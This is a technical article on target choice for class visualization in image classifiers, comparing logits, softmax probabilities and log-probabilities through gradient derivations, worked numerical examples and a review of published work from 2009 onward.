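# Class logits and softmax probabilities as targets for feature visualization

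## Making an image for a class, and the choice of target made in 2013

Feature visualization is a group of methods for studying a trained neural network by constructing inputs that make a chosen part of it respond strongly. Applied to an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, these methods can produce one picture per category, such as a synthetic goldfish that the network scores as highly as possible for "goldfish". Researchers use these class visualizations to find out which colours, textures, parts and surroundings a classifier associates with a label. The picture depends on both the network and the target, which is the quantity the procedure is designed to increase. Each class has two obvious targets, one just before the classifier's final computation and one just after. Most work since 2013 has used the earlier one.

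### Logits and probabilities

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers, three colour values for each pixel. Layer after layer turns this array into other lists of numbers, the activations, and the last such list summarizes the image in whatever terms helped during training. In the well-known networks of the early 2010s it had 4,096 entries. From this list, h, the last layer computes one number per class. For class c it multiplies every entry by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a learned constant:

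z_c = w_c · h + b_c

The result is the logit of class c, which can be any real number. It is also called the class score, the unnormalized score or the pre-softmax activation. Much of the work on class visualization uses classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, so a network trained on it computes 1,000 logits for each image.

Logits are awkward to read by themselves, and most classifiers therefore end with a function named the softmax, which turns all the logits together into probabilities:

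p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all classes j makes the results add up to 1. Some papers call p_c the class posterior. The logit z_c uses only the weights of class c, while p_c changes whenever any logit in the layer changes.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, and for some image the logits are 4 for goldfish, 3 for lemon and 1 for sparrow. The softmax gives goldfish a probability of about 71 percent. If a change to the image lowers the lemon logit to 0 and the sparrow logit to −2, the goldfish probability rises to about 98 percent, even though the goldfish logit is still 4.

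### The optimization loop and the need for an image prior

The standard way to make the picture is activation maximization: changing an input by gradient ascent, with the network's weights frozen, until a chosen unit responds strongly. A unit is any single number that the network computes, whether deep inside it or in its last layer. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, write the procedure as one repeated update,

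x_(t+1) = x_t + ε · ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t

where x_t is the image after t steps, a(x_t) is the activation of the chosen unit and ε is a small step size. In practice the loop runs like this:

1. Start from some image, usually random noise or a uniform grey.
2. Run the image forward through the network and read off the activation.
3. Run the computation backward to get the gradient, which states for every colour value of every pixel how much the activation would rise if that value rose slightly.
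4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds or once the activation is high enough.

Training a network uses the same backward computation to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes instead.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the loop without added constraints, starting from a random image, on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the 2012 network AlexNet. The final image excited the unit strongly and the network classified it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes such results as collections of "hacks": extreme pixel values, high-frequency patterns, and common motifs repeated without any overall structure.

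It is only partly clear why noise dominates these images. Yosinski and colleagues measured the edge detectors in a network's first layer and found that the five tuned to the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five tuned to the finest. They tentatively suggest that later layers must give the fine detectors larger weights to make use of both, and that the gradient favours fine detail because it passes back through those weights. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point instead to layers that skip or merge neighbouring positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they add that nobody fully understands the effect.

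The remedy is an image prior, which is any penalty, constraint or generative model that keeps the optimized image close to natural images. In its simplest form, the prior is a penalty R(x), and the procedure searches for the image that maximizes a(x) − R(x). An L2 penalty makes R a multiple of the sum of squared pixel values, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating. Blurring the image slightly every few steps keeps fine noise from building up, but also softens real edges. Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so only patterns that excite the unit regardless of the shift can build up. A generator network, trained to produce realistic pictures, can also serve as the prior. The procedure then optimizes the generator's input code instead of the pixels, which limits the search to images the generator can produce.

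These priors vary considerably in strength. With no prior the result is an adversarial pattern, and the strongest possible prior amounts to picking photographs out of the training set. Learned generators give the most lifelike pictures, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the classifier and what came from the prior. This matters when comparing targets, because a picture can look bad for lack of a prior, whatever the target, and a strong enough prior can make almost any target look good.

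### The 2013 paper

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, believed they were the first to apply activation maximization to ImageNet classifiers. They trained a network with five convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image) and two fully connected layers on 1.2 million labelled images. The classifier was decent for its time. On the validation set, its top guess was wrong for 39.7 percent of images, and its top five guesses missed the right answer for 17.7 percent.

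For a class c, they looked for the image I that maximizes

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here S_c(I) is the logit, which they call the class score, ‖I‖² is the sum of squared pixel values, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They started from an all-zero image because the network had been trained on images with the training-set average subtracted, and they added that average back at the end to make the result viewable. The pictures showed recognizable objects, often with several aspects of the object's appearance in one image.

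In one short paragraph, Simonyan and colleagues explain that they optimized the class score before the softmax, S_c, to keep the process focused on class c. A higher posterior, P_c, "can be achieved by minimising the scores of other classes", they write. They had also tried optimizing P_c, found the results "not visually prominent", and took this as confirmation of their intuition.

The first half of this is arithmetic, and the goldfish example above is an instance of it. Below, "competitor suppression" means raising a class's probability by lowering the logits of other classes instead of raising its own. The formula shows that suppression is possible. Whether an optimizer does this, and how much, is an empirical question that depends on the gradient of each target, which the next section works out.

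The second half is an observation with very little attached to it. The paper shows no image made with the posterior and gives no count of classes tried. It does not state the step size, the number of steps or the value of λ for either target, nor whether the posterior runs used the same λ as the logit runs. That last omission could matter a lot. A probability can never exceed 1 and a logit has no ceiling, so a penalty that is mild next to a logit of 50 may swamp a probability, and the loop would then return a faint image for reasons that have nothing to do with other classes. (The phrase "not visually prominent" would fit a faint image rather well, but this is a guess.)

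A poor picture also doesn't confirm the proposed cause by itself. To test it, one could have recorded all 1,000 logits at the start and end of a run that maximized the posterior, and checked whether the competitors' logits fell while the chosen class's stayed the same. The paper reports no such figures, so the standard justification for using the logit began as an argument plus an impression. The intuition may still be right, and a passing remark was reasonable in a paper mainly about the pictures themselves and a method for highlighting the influential pixels of a photograph.

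### How the logit became the usual target

Reading a unit before its final nonlinearity predates the 2013 paper. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They studied networks trained without labels on 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural photographs. There were no classes, so they visualized hidden units. They rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the training examples, using this hard constraint instead of a penalty. Most runs from nine random starting points arrived at roughly the same pattern, which surprised them. On 20 by 20 pixel patches, that agreement broke down.

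A footnote in the report defines the activation as the total input to the unit plus its bias, which is the value before the sigmoid function maps it into the range from 0 to 1. The same image maximizes the value before and after the sigmoid, because a sigmoid has a single input and its output always rises with that input. The softmax output for one class also depends on the logits of the other classes, so the choice between the two values began to matter only when researchers applied the method to the output layer of a classifier with many classes.

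Erhan and colleagues also fed the optimal pattern for each unit to all the other units, and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the units they were made for. Simonyan and colleagues published no equivalent test for their classes.

In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues made nine images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using a network nearly identical to AlexNet. They optimized the logits in layer fc8, which they described as the output "just before the final softmax", and gave no reason for stopping there. Their formula covers any unit in any layer, including fc8, so the logit was the default target. They focused on improving the priors because they thought weak priors had caused the unrealistic images in earlier work, including Simonyan and colleagues'. They combined L2 decay, Gaussian blur and two rules that set unimportant pixels to zero, tried 300 random settings of these,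 and kept four that complemented one another. They released their code and the finished images, and anyone who built on them inherited the target as well.

Olah and colleagues list the objectives one can optimize: a neuron, a channel (the same feature detector at all positions), a whole layer, and, for classes, either the logit or the probability. They write that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely, and they recommend logits because "from our experience" these give better visual quality. Simonyan and colleagues gave the same two reasons in 2013, one based on the softmax formula and the other on how the images looked. Olah and colleagues had made a great many such images, but they were less sure of the cause. They suggest that the softmax may simply be hard to optimize through, and they consider probabilities a principled target when a strong generative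 model serves as the prior.

Software developers then put the recommendation into practice. Olah and colleagues published their code as a library, Lucid. According to *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023), Xplique, a later toolkit for explaining neural networks, builds on Lucid. The first worked example on Xplique's *Feature Visualization* documentation page optimizes ten logits and notes, "we recommend to remove the softmax activation of your network". The page gives no reason. The advice matters in practice because many models include the softmax in their last layer, and Xplique lets users select a layer by its position. A user who selects the last layer of such a model gets probabilities, perhaps without noticing.

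The convention has also shaped how researchers measure progress. Fel and colleagues introduced a method, MACO, which fixes the strength of each spatial frequency in the image to its average over natural photographs and optimizes only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. To compare it with two older methods, they made 500 images, each maximizing the logit of one ImageNet class, and scored how closely these resembled real pictures. On FlexiViT, one of the three networks tested, the distance to natural images was 231 for MACO and 250 and 247 for the older methods (lower is better). A benchmark that uses only output logits as targets can rank image priors, but it cannot show whether another target would have done better.

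Most recent work also uses logits. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, visualized classes in three convolutional networks and in a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They maximized the logit because a class can have a high probability without a high logit if the other classes' logits are low. This is the 2013 argument, and they also did not test the softmax probability as a target. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, applied the method to microscope images of tissue, with one model for nine colorectal tissue types and another for eleven cancers. They ran 8,192 steps per image and state that raw logits gave the most coherent and recognizable pictures. They give no measurements to support this, so it is one more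 experienced opinion, although from a quite different kind of image.

Maximizing a class logit can be useful even when nobody looks at the resulting image. In federated learning, many parties train a shared model without pooling their data, and a central server has to decide how much weight to give each party's contribution. In *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues, 2026), the server runs activation maximization on every party's model, class by class, for 200 steps, using the 2013 objective of the logit minus an L2 penalty. It keeps the logit value reached, on the reasoning that a model trained on few examples of a class cannot be pushed to a high score for it. The logit is probably the better target here for a separate reason. A probability cannot exceed 1, and a model could get close to 1 by suppressing competing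 classes even if it had learned little about the class itself.

Some newer methods use neither the logit nor the probability as a target. For a given class, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes a random selection of real images, records how the activations inside the network are distributed, and optimizes a new image until its activations follow a similar distribution. Unlike activation maximization, this method requires real images of the class.

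### An exception from genomics

Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Motif*, maximized the softmax probability instead of the logit. They trained networks to decide whether a 101-letter stretch of DNA contains a binding site for a given transcription factor, a protein that attaches to DNA and regulates genes. They then searched for the input that maximizes the probability of "binding site", starting from a table in which all four letters are equally likely at every position. The optimized table is a motif, a pattern of preferred letters that biologists can compare with known ones. They cite Simonyan and colleagues and Yosinski and colleagues for similar methods, but do not mention that both optimized the logit. Their follow-up, *Deep Motif Dashboard* (2016), compares three network designs. It uses the same target and refers to a "probability (or score)", as if the two were interchangeable.

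A reference database held motifs for 57 of the 108 proteins studied, and for 36 of these the optimized motif matched a known one, though at a lenient significance threshold. For 29 of the 57, the optimized motif outscored the reference motif on more than half of the test sequences. The formula in both papers adds the L2 term, while the 2013 objective subtracts it. Adding the term would reward large values, so the sign may be a misprint. In the first paper, at least, clipping the values to the range from 0 to 1 limits the effect.

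It would be a mistake to take this as evidence that probability targets work for ImageNet. The DNA networks had only two classes, "binding site" (+) and "no binding site" (−), and in that case the softmax reduces to

p_+ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_+ − z_−)))

Apart from the penalty term, maximizing this probability is the same as maximizing the difference between the two logits. An input can still raise the probability by suppressing the competing logit, but the only competitor is the absence of a binding site, so evidence against it is evidence for a site. An ImageNet class has 999 competitors, and an image can lower the lawnmower and teapot logits without looking any more like a goldfish.

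## What each target's gradient changes in the network's outputs

The target's gradient determines how much of a rise in probability comes from raising the class's own logit and how much comes from suppressing competing classes, which Simonyan and colleagues wanted to avoid. Besides the logit z_c and the probability p_c, the target can be the log-probability log p_c. Its gradient is the easiest of the three to interpret, and classifiers already train on it, because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_c for the correct class c.

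### The three gradients

Let ∇z_j be the gradient of class j's logit with respect to the image. If the target is the logit of class c, each step follows ∇z_c alone.

The probability depends on every logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, differentiate the softmax formula with the quotient rule, and the result is short:

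∂p_c/∂z_c = p_c (1 − p_c)

∂p_c/∂z_j = −p_c p_j, for every other class j

Raising the class's own logit raises its probability. Raising another class's logit lowers it, in proportion to the probability that the other class already has. Each logit in turn depends on the image, so the chain rule multiplies these derivatives by the logits' own gradients and adds the products:

∇p_c = p_c (∇z_c − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j)

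The sum runs over all classes, including c, and is an average of the logit gradients weighted by each class's current probability.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula turns the division into a subtraction, log p_c = z_c − log Σ_j exp(z_j). The subtracted term is the LogSumExp of the logits, which lies at or slightly above the largest of them when one logit dominates. Its gradient is the same weighted average, so

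∇log p_c = ∇z_c − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

Because the probabilities add up to 1, ∇z_c equals Σ_j p_j ∇z_c. The two terms then merge into one sum, from which class c itself drops out:

∇log p_c = Σ_(j≠c) p_j (∇z_c − ∇z_j)

In this form, each rival class j pushes the target's logit z_c up by p_j and its own logit down by the same amount. The total upward push on z_c therefore equals the sum of the downward pushes on all the other logits. Most of the downward push goes to the most probable rivals, since a class with a probability of 0.7 receives 700 times as much as a class with 0.001.

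A change to the image therefore raises p_c only if it raises z_c by more than it raises the probability-weighted average of all the logits. A detail in the image can thus raise the goldfish logit while lowering the goldfish probability. *ECSEL* (2026), which describes a classifier built from explicit equations, derives the same condition for a proportional change in a single input feature.

The gradient ∇p_c is ∇log p_c multiplied by the number p_c, so the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. Without an image prior, and with very small steps, a run on the probability and a run on the log-probability pass through the same images at different speeds. Lerma and Lucas got results consistent with this when they drew heatmaps of the parts of a photograph that matter most for a class, using gradients of the softmax output and then of its logarithm. With Grad-CAM,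 a common method that uses the gradient at a single image, the heatmaps barely differed, presumably because scaling the map for display removes a constant factor. They did differ with a variant that combines gradients from a series of images, along which p_c changes.

### A worked example with 1,000 classes

For example, a classifier with 1,000 classes might give an image a logit of 5 for the target class, 8 for one rival and 0 for each of the other 998 classes. The exponentials of these logits are about 148 for the target and 2,981 for the rival, and the others sum to 998. The target's probability is 148 divided by 4,127, or about 0.036. The rival's probability is 0.722, and each of the other classes has 0.00024.

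The target class's softmax probability can reach about 0.957 either when its logit rises from 5 to about 11.4 and the other logits stay fixed, or when its logit stays at 5 and all 999 others fall to −5.

Suppressing only the strong rival wouldn't give the target a high probability. Even if the rival's logit fell without limit, the remaining 998 classes would still contribute 998 to the softmax denominator, against the target's 148, and the target's probability would not rise above about 0.13. Together, those weak classes contribute as much as one class with a logit of 6.9. To reach a high probability by suppressing competitors alone, an image has to lower the logits of almost all the other classes.

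The starting derivatives, for each of the three targets, are as follows.

| Derivative with respect to | Logit z_c | Probability p_c | Log-probability log p_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| the target's logit | 1 | 0.035 | 0.964 |
| the strong rival's logit | 0 | −0.026 | −0.722 |
| each of the other 998 logits | 0 | −0.0000087 | −0.00024 |
| those 998 logits together | 0 | −0.0087 | −0.242 |

Suppose an image could move all the logits independently and with equal ease, so that each moved in proportion to its derivative. If we follow the gradient of the log-probability in tiny steps from this start, the target class reaches a probability of 0.957 when its logit is about 10.3 and the rival's is about 5.7. The other 998 logits have each fallen by about 0.003. The upward and downward pushes are equal in total, but roughly four fifths of the gain in log-odds, the logarithm of p_c / (1 − p_c), comes from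 the rise in the target's own logit. The downward push on the rival weakens as the rival loses probability, and the rest of the downward push is spread over 998 classes, where it has little effect.

Under this assumption, maximizing the log-probability mostly raises the target class's logit rather than lowering the others. The same is true of the probability, because its gradient points in the same direction. Real networks violate this assumption because their logits share almost all of their computation.

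### Where the gradients shrink

The logit's derivative with respect to itself is always 1. For the other two targets, the derivative with respect to the logit shrinks as a run proceeds or is already small at the start. The table gives these derivatives at several stages.

| Current probability of the class | Logit target | Probability target | Log-probability target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
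| 0.036 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.964 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.957 | 1 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

When the target class has a low probability, only the plain probability's gradient shrinks, because it equals the log-probability's gradient multiplied by p_c. When all 1,000 logits are equal, p_c is 0.001, so the gradient is a thousandth of the log-probability's. If the target in the worked example had started at a logit of 0 instead of 5, p_c would have been about 0.00025, four times smaller again. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) compares the three gradients and notes that this factor goes to zero with the probability and that taking the logarithm removes it.

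A small gradient alone only slows the optimization, and a larger step size can make up for it. It matters more with an image prior, because the prior's penalty doesn't shrink along with the gradient. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2026), in *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers*, study a closely related problem, which is to find the input nearest to a given one that a fixed classifier assigns to a chosen class. Their objective adds a squared-distance penalty to −log p_c, and they prove that it has exactly one minimum for a classifier with a single linear layer. With −p_c in place of −log p_c, the guarantee fails even for two classes. They report that the objective then seems to have a local minimum very near the starting point, which is useless as an answer and makes a useful one hard to find. This is probably because the probability is so flat near the start that a slight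 penalty cancels its gradient. The proof applies to a linear classifier, so it covers the last layer of a deep network but not the whole network as a function of the pixels.

The gradients of both the probability and the log-probability shrink as p_c approaches 1, because both contain the factor 1 − p_c. In the worked example, once the class probability has reached 0.957, the log-probability can rise by only another 0.044, whereas raising the logit from 11.4 to 20 would add 8.6 to a logit target. A probability target therefore provides almost no gradient for further change once p_c is close to 1, and any penalty on the image then dominates the optimization. A logit target has the same derivative at every stage, and *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) gives this as the reason it avoids the shrinking gradient.

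The lead a logit needs for a high softmax probability depends on the number of classes. With two classes, a lead of 6 gives a probability of 0.998, and a lead of 20 leaves the other class with about two billionths. With 1,000 classes and the other 999 logits tied, the target needs a lead of about 11.5 to reach 0.99.

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, tracked logits while optimizing targeted adversarial examples, which are photographs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier assign a chosen wrong label. They compared several objectives on 50 such images using ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. When they minimized cross-entropy, which is the same as maximizing log p_c, the logits of the target class and its two strongest competitors rose sharply in the first few iterations. The target's lead then levelled off at around 10, after which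 all three logits fell together. When they maximized the logit instead, the target's logit and its lead both kept growing, and the competitors' logits also rose considerably.

These curves come from tiny changes to photographs, whereas a class visualization starts from noise or grey and can change the image without such a limit. Still, the curves directly measure the logits under the two targets, and they agree with the formulas on the main points. The log-probability run stops widening the target's lead, and the logit run raises other classes' logits along with the target's.

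Vanishing length is probably not the whole explanation of the plateau, however. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, use a form of the gradient that separates its length from its direction. For the log-probability it reads

∇log p_c = (1 − p_c) (∇z_c − Σ_(j≠c) α_j ∇z_j), with α_j = p_j / (1 − p_c)

Here α_j is rival j's share of the non-target probability. In the worked example the strong rival's share is 0.75, and the other 998 rivals split the remaining 0.25. As p_c approaches 1, the factor in front of the bracket goes to zero, but the bracket generally does not. An optimizer that rescales every gradient to a fixed length would therefore keep moving in the bracket's direction even when p_c is close to 1. Attacks of the kind Weng and colleagues study usually step by the sign of the gradient, which discards its length. If theirs did too, something else must have helped stop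 the target's lead from growing, perhaps the limit on how far each pixel may change.

### The pull on the last layer's features

The last layer is the simplest place to see the difference in direction, because it is linear. Since z_c = w_c · h + b_c, the gradient of the logit with respect to the features h is the weight vector w_c, whatever the image. For the log-probability, Weng and colleagues derive a sum over the other classes of p_j (w_c − w_j), which is the same as

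w_c − Σ_j p_j w_j

The gradient of a class's logit with respect to the features is the class's weight vector. The gradient of its log-probability is that vector minus the probability-weighted mean of all the classes' weight vectors, and this mean changes with the probabilities.

A toy classifier has two features, orange-yellow colour and fins. Its weights on (colour, fins) are (2, 2) for goldfish, (3, 0) for lemon and (0, 0) for sparrow. Suppose the current image gives goldfish a probability of 0.2, lemon 0.7 and sparrow 0.1. The gradient of the goldfish logit with respect to the features is (2, 2), which favours more colour and more fins. The gradient of the goldfish log-probability is (2, 2) minus the probability-weighted mean of the three weight vectors, (2.5, 0.4). The result is (−0.5, 1.6), which favours more fins and slightly less colour. It favours less colour because colour raises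 the lemon logit more than the goldfish logit, and lemon is currently the most probable class.

The table shows how the logits change if the features move a distance of 1 in each direction.

| Direction of the step | Goldfish logit | Lemon logit | Goldfish's gain on lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient of the goldfish logit | +2.83 | +2.12 | +0.71 |
| gradient of the goldfish log-probability | +1.31 | −0.89 | +2.21 |

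The logit step raises the goldfish score as much as possible, but raises the lemon score nearly as much. The log-probability step raises the goldfish score only about half as much, but increases it relative to the lemon score three times as much. This step doesn't add colour, but it would have if sparrow had been ahead, with probability 0.7 against lemon's 0.1, because the log-probability gradient would then have pointed along (1.3, 1.6). The direction of the log-probability gradient depends on which rival classes are ahead, while the direction of the logit gradient at this layer never changes.

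In extreme cases, maximizing the log-probability can lower the class's own logit. If a rival's weight vector points the same way as w_c but is longer, moving the features along that direction raises both logits, but the rival's rises faster. Gradient ascent on the log-probability therefore moves the features the opposite way, and both logits fall. A similar form of competitor suppression may explain why all three logits shrink late in Weng and colleagues' cross-entropy runs.

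Weng and colleagues also tried a target between the two, dividing all logits by a constant temperature T before applying the softmax. A large T makes the probabilities nearly equal, so the mean that the log-probability subtracts becomes the plain average of all the weight vectors, almost regardless of the image. In the worked example, T = 20 lowers the strong rival's probability from 0.722 to 0.0015, barely above the 0.001 of a class with logit 0. The high temperature thus removes the extra push against strong rivals and also delays the point at which the gradient fades. On ResNet-50, the logit curves for T = 20 were very similar to those for the plain logit target.

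### From the last layer to the pixels

The optimizer can change the features h only by changing pixels, which affect h through all the earlier layers. *S4ST* (2024), another paper on targeted adversarial examples, writes the pixel gradient as the gradient with respect to the features multiplied by ∂h/∂x, the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel. This matrix can amplify some directions in feature space and nearly erase others. In a given image, small pixel changes may raise the colour feature easily and the fins feature hardly at all. The pixel step then favours colour, even if the gradient with respect to h is larger for fins.

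The effect on any logit z_i of a small step ε along the gradient of the log-probability is approximately

change in z_i ≈ ε (∇z_i · ∇z_c − Σ_j p_j ∇z_i · ∇z_j)

A small step of size ε along the gradient of the logit z_c changes each logit z_i by approximately ε ∇z_i · ∇z_c. The dot product measures how much the pixel changes that raise one logit also raise the other. When i = c, it is the squared length of the logit's gradient, which measures how sensitive that logit is to changes in the image.

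Unequal sensitivity to the pixels can overturn the result of the worked example. Suppose the strong rival's logit is five times as sensitive to the pixels as the target's, and the two gradients do not overlap. The derivatives of the log-probability are still 0.964 on the target and −0.722 on the rival, but the change in each logit also scales with its squared sensitivity, which multiplies the rival's change by 25. The first step then lowers the rival's logit about 19 times as much as it raises the target's.

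Overlap among the weak classes also matters. A derivative of −0.00024 on each of 998 logits is negligible if each logit responds to its own separate set of pixel changes. But if all 998 respond in the same way to the same change, as they might if that change weakened every feature the network detects, their contributions add up and each logit falls 998 times as fast. Optimization could then lower the whole output layer, which would be implausible if the logits were independent. The softmax formula doesn't determine which case applies, because that depends on the trained network and the image reached so far.

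Some measurements exist for small steps from real photographs. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated an experiment by Wang and Wang on nine pretrained networks and the ImageNet validation images. They nudged the pixels along four directions, allowing each colour value to change by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness level out of 255:

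- the gradient of the correct class's logit;
- that gradient minus the gradients of all other logits, equally weighted;
- that gradient minus the gradient of the strongest rival's logit;
- that gradient minus the rivals' gradients weighted by α_j, which is the direction of the probability's gradient.

The logit gradient and the equally weighted contrast raised the logit. The contrast with the strongest rival and the α-weighted contrast raised the probability and the networks' accuracy. The choice of gradient therefore affects the networks' outputs even when the change to the image is too small to see. The experiment shows this for images near photographs, but runs that build an image from scratch move much further from photographs.

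In photographs, the logits of similar classes can overlap because they rely on the same object. Wang and Wang give the example of a bird that a classifier labels a northern fulmar with probability 0.731 and a black-footed albatross with probability 0.221. They made a Grad-CAM heatmap from each species' logit, and both maps highlighted the bird itself. They then blurred the regions that counted against the albatross on its map, which should have raised the albatross probability but lowered it to 0.013. With a map based on the probability, the same procedure raised it to 0.835. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) also reports that evidence maps for similar classes, such as dog breeds or kinds of elephant, look much alike before the softmax and rather different after it.

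### Two-class and sigmoid heads

With only two classes there is a single rival, and the gradient of the log-probability reduces to

∇log p_1 = (1 − p_1) (∇z_1 − ∇z_2)

With two classes, the softmax probability depends only on the difference between the logits, as in the DNA networks. Its gradient pushes z_2 down exactly as hard as it pushes z_1 up, because no other classes share the downward push. The University of Edinburgh's lecture notes *w6c softmax regression* explain that adding the same vector to both classes' weights gives the same predictions, and that setting one class's weights to zero turns the model into logistic regression, which has a single output. Wang and Wang prove that, under gradient descent, the difference w_1 − w_2 in a two-class softmax is equivalent to the weight vector of a one-output model.

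Visualizing z_1 alone can therefore mislead in a two-class network, because the prediction also depends on z_2. How much it misleads depends on training. If the training loss includes an L2 penalty on the last layer's weights, the penalty for a given difference w_1 − w_2 is smallest when w_1 = −w_2. Maximizing z_1 then pushes the features in the same direction as maximizing z_1 − z_2. Without the penalty, gradient descent leaves the sum w_1 + w_2 at its initial value. That sum still contributes to z_1, so it affects the image without affecting the classification. Wang and Wang recommend explaining the difference z_1 − z_2, which is also the safer target for a two-class visualization.

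Some classifiers have no softmax at all. A network that labels everything present in a picture, so that "dog" and "sofa" can both be true, usually puts a separate sigmoid on each logit: p_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_c)). The gradients are then

∇p_c = p_c (1 − p_c) ∇z_c

∇log p_c = (1 − p_c) ∇z_c

With a sigmoid output, the gradients of the probability p_c and its logarithm contain no terms for other classes, so neither target directly suppresses them. Both gradients point along ∇z_c, the gradient of the logit, so without an image penalty the three targets differ only in how fast they change the image. Optimizing the probability can be very slow, because at a logit of −10 its gradient is about 0.000045 times that of the logit. The gradients of the probability and its logarithm both shrink toward zero as p_c approaches 1, so with an image penalty, optimization can stop at different images for the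 three targets.

A sigmoid also makes the sign of a logit meaningful, because a logit of zero gives a probability of one half whatever the other classes' logits are. A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it ignores whether a given logit is positive or negative. For this reason, *Beyond Softmax* (2025) keeps a network's softmax head to choose the label but adds a sigmoid branch to supply the evidence for heatmaps that locate an object in a photograph.

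## Why probability targets gave worse images: two explanations and the evidence

Simonyan and colleagues blamed the suppression of competing classes for their poor probability images. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues call this the standard explanation and offer an alternative, that the softmax is hard to optimize through. A year earlier, in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues had similarly suggested that the poor results might come from "ill-conditioned optimization", meaning that the gradient is far larger in some places than in others, so no single step size suits the whole run.

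Both explanations concern the gradient of the class probability p_c. Competitor suppression is about its direction, which depends on the rival classes, and hard optimization is about its length, which shrinks when p_c is near 0 or 1. Using the logit as the target removes both the dependence on rival classes and the shrinking, so better images from logits fit both explanations equally well.

### What each explanation predicts

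Switching from p_c to log p_c removes the factor p_c from the gradient without changing its direction. If the images are worse because the optimizer suppresses the other classes, log p_c should give worse images too, but if they are worse because the gradient is tiny at the start of a run, log p_c should fix them. The gradient of log p_c still shrinks as p_c approaches 1, so the hard-optimization explanation covers two separate difficulties.

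Two other changes help tell the causes apart. One is to rescale the class gradient to a fixed length at every step. The other is to drop the softmax and maximize the margin, which is the class's logit minus the largest other logit. The margin's gradient with respect to the logits never shrinks, but an image can still raise the margin by lowering the largest other logit.

| Suspected cause | Use log p_c instead of p_c | Rescale every step | Maximize the margin |
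|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor suppression | no better | no better | little better |
| Tiny gradient at low probability | better | better | better |
| Tiny gradient at high probability | no better | better | better |

The gradients of p_c and log p_c differ only in scale, so comparing the two targets with an optimizer that rescales its steps will show no difference, whatever the true cause of the worse images.

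The softmax can also cause trouble through rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_c rounds to exactly 1 once the other classes together lie about 17 logits behind the target. The derivative with respect to the target's own logit is then exactly zero, and only tiny gradients that lower the other logits remain. An optimizer that rescales its steps would do nothing from that point on except lower those logits. p_c can also round to 0, but only when the target trails by roughly 100 logits, which is probably rare for an image of noise or plain grey. Programmers avoid rounding to 0 by computing log p_c directly from the logits with the LogSumExp trick.

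### Two reports on the log-probability

Olah and colleagues tried optimizing what they call "the LogSumExp of the logits". This must be shorthand for the class logit minus the LogSumExp, because the LogSumExp alone doesn't single out any class. They understood that this objective had helped with adversarial examples, and they describe it as equivalent to optimizing the softmax but generally more tractable. In their experience, it worked no better than optimizing the raw probabilities.

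This result is evidence against the tiny gradient at low probability as the cause, but not against the other two causes. The evidence is weak because the outcome depends on the optimizer. Adam, a very common one, divides each step by a running average of the gradient's recent size. This largely cancels the factor p_c while the probability is still small, so switching to log p_c would make little difference. Olah and colleagues give no images or measurements for the comparison, and they don't name the optimizer where they report it.

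Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, found the log-probability well behaved, and in the supplement to *Plug & Play* they recommend it for future work on activation maximization. They write that the logit has worked well in practice but isn't quite the right term under their theory. The softmax probability had performed poorly, and contrary to the standard explanation, they suspect the cause was its ill-conditioning "rather than the inclusion of logits from other classes".

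Their images, however, came from a generator network trained to produce realistic pictures, which is a very strong image prior. Olah and colleagues say that such priors fix the problem with probabilities whatever its cause. Success with log p_c under such a prior would be expected under either explanation, so the two reports may not conflict.

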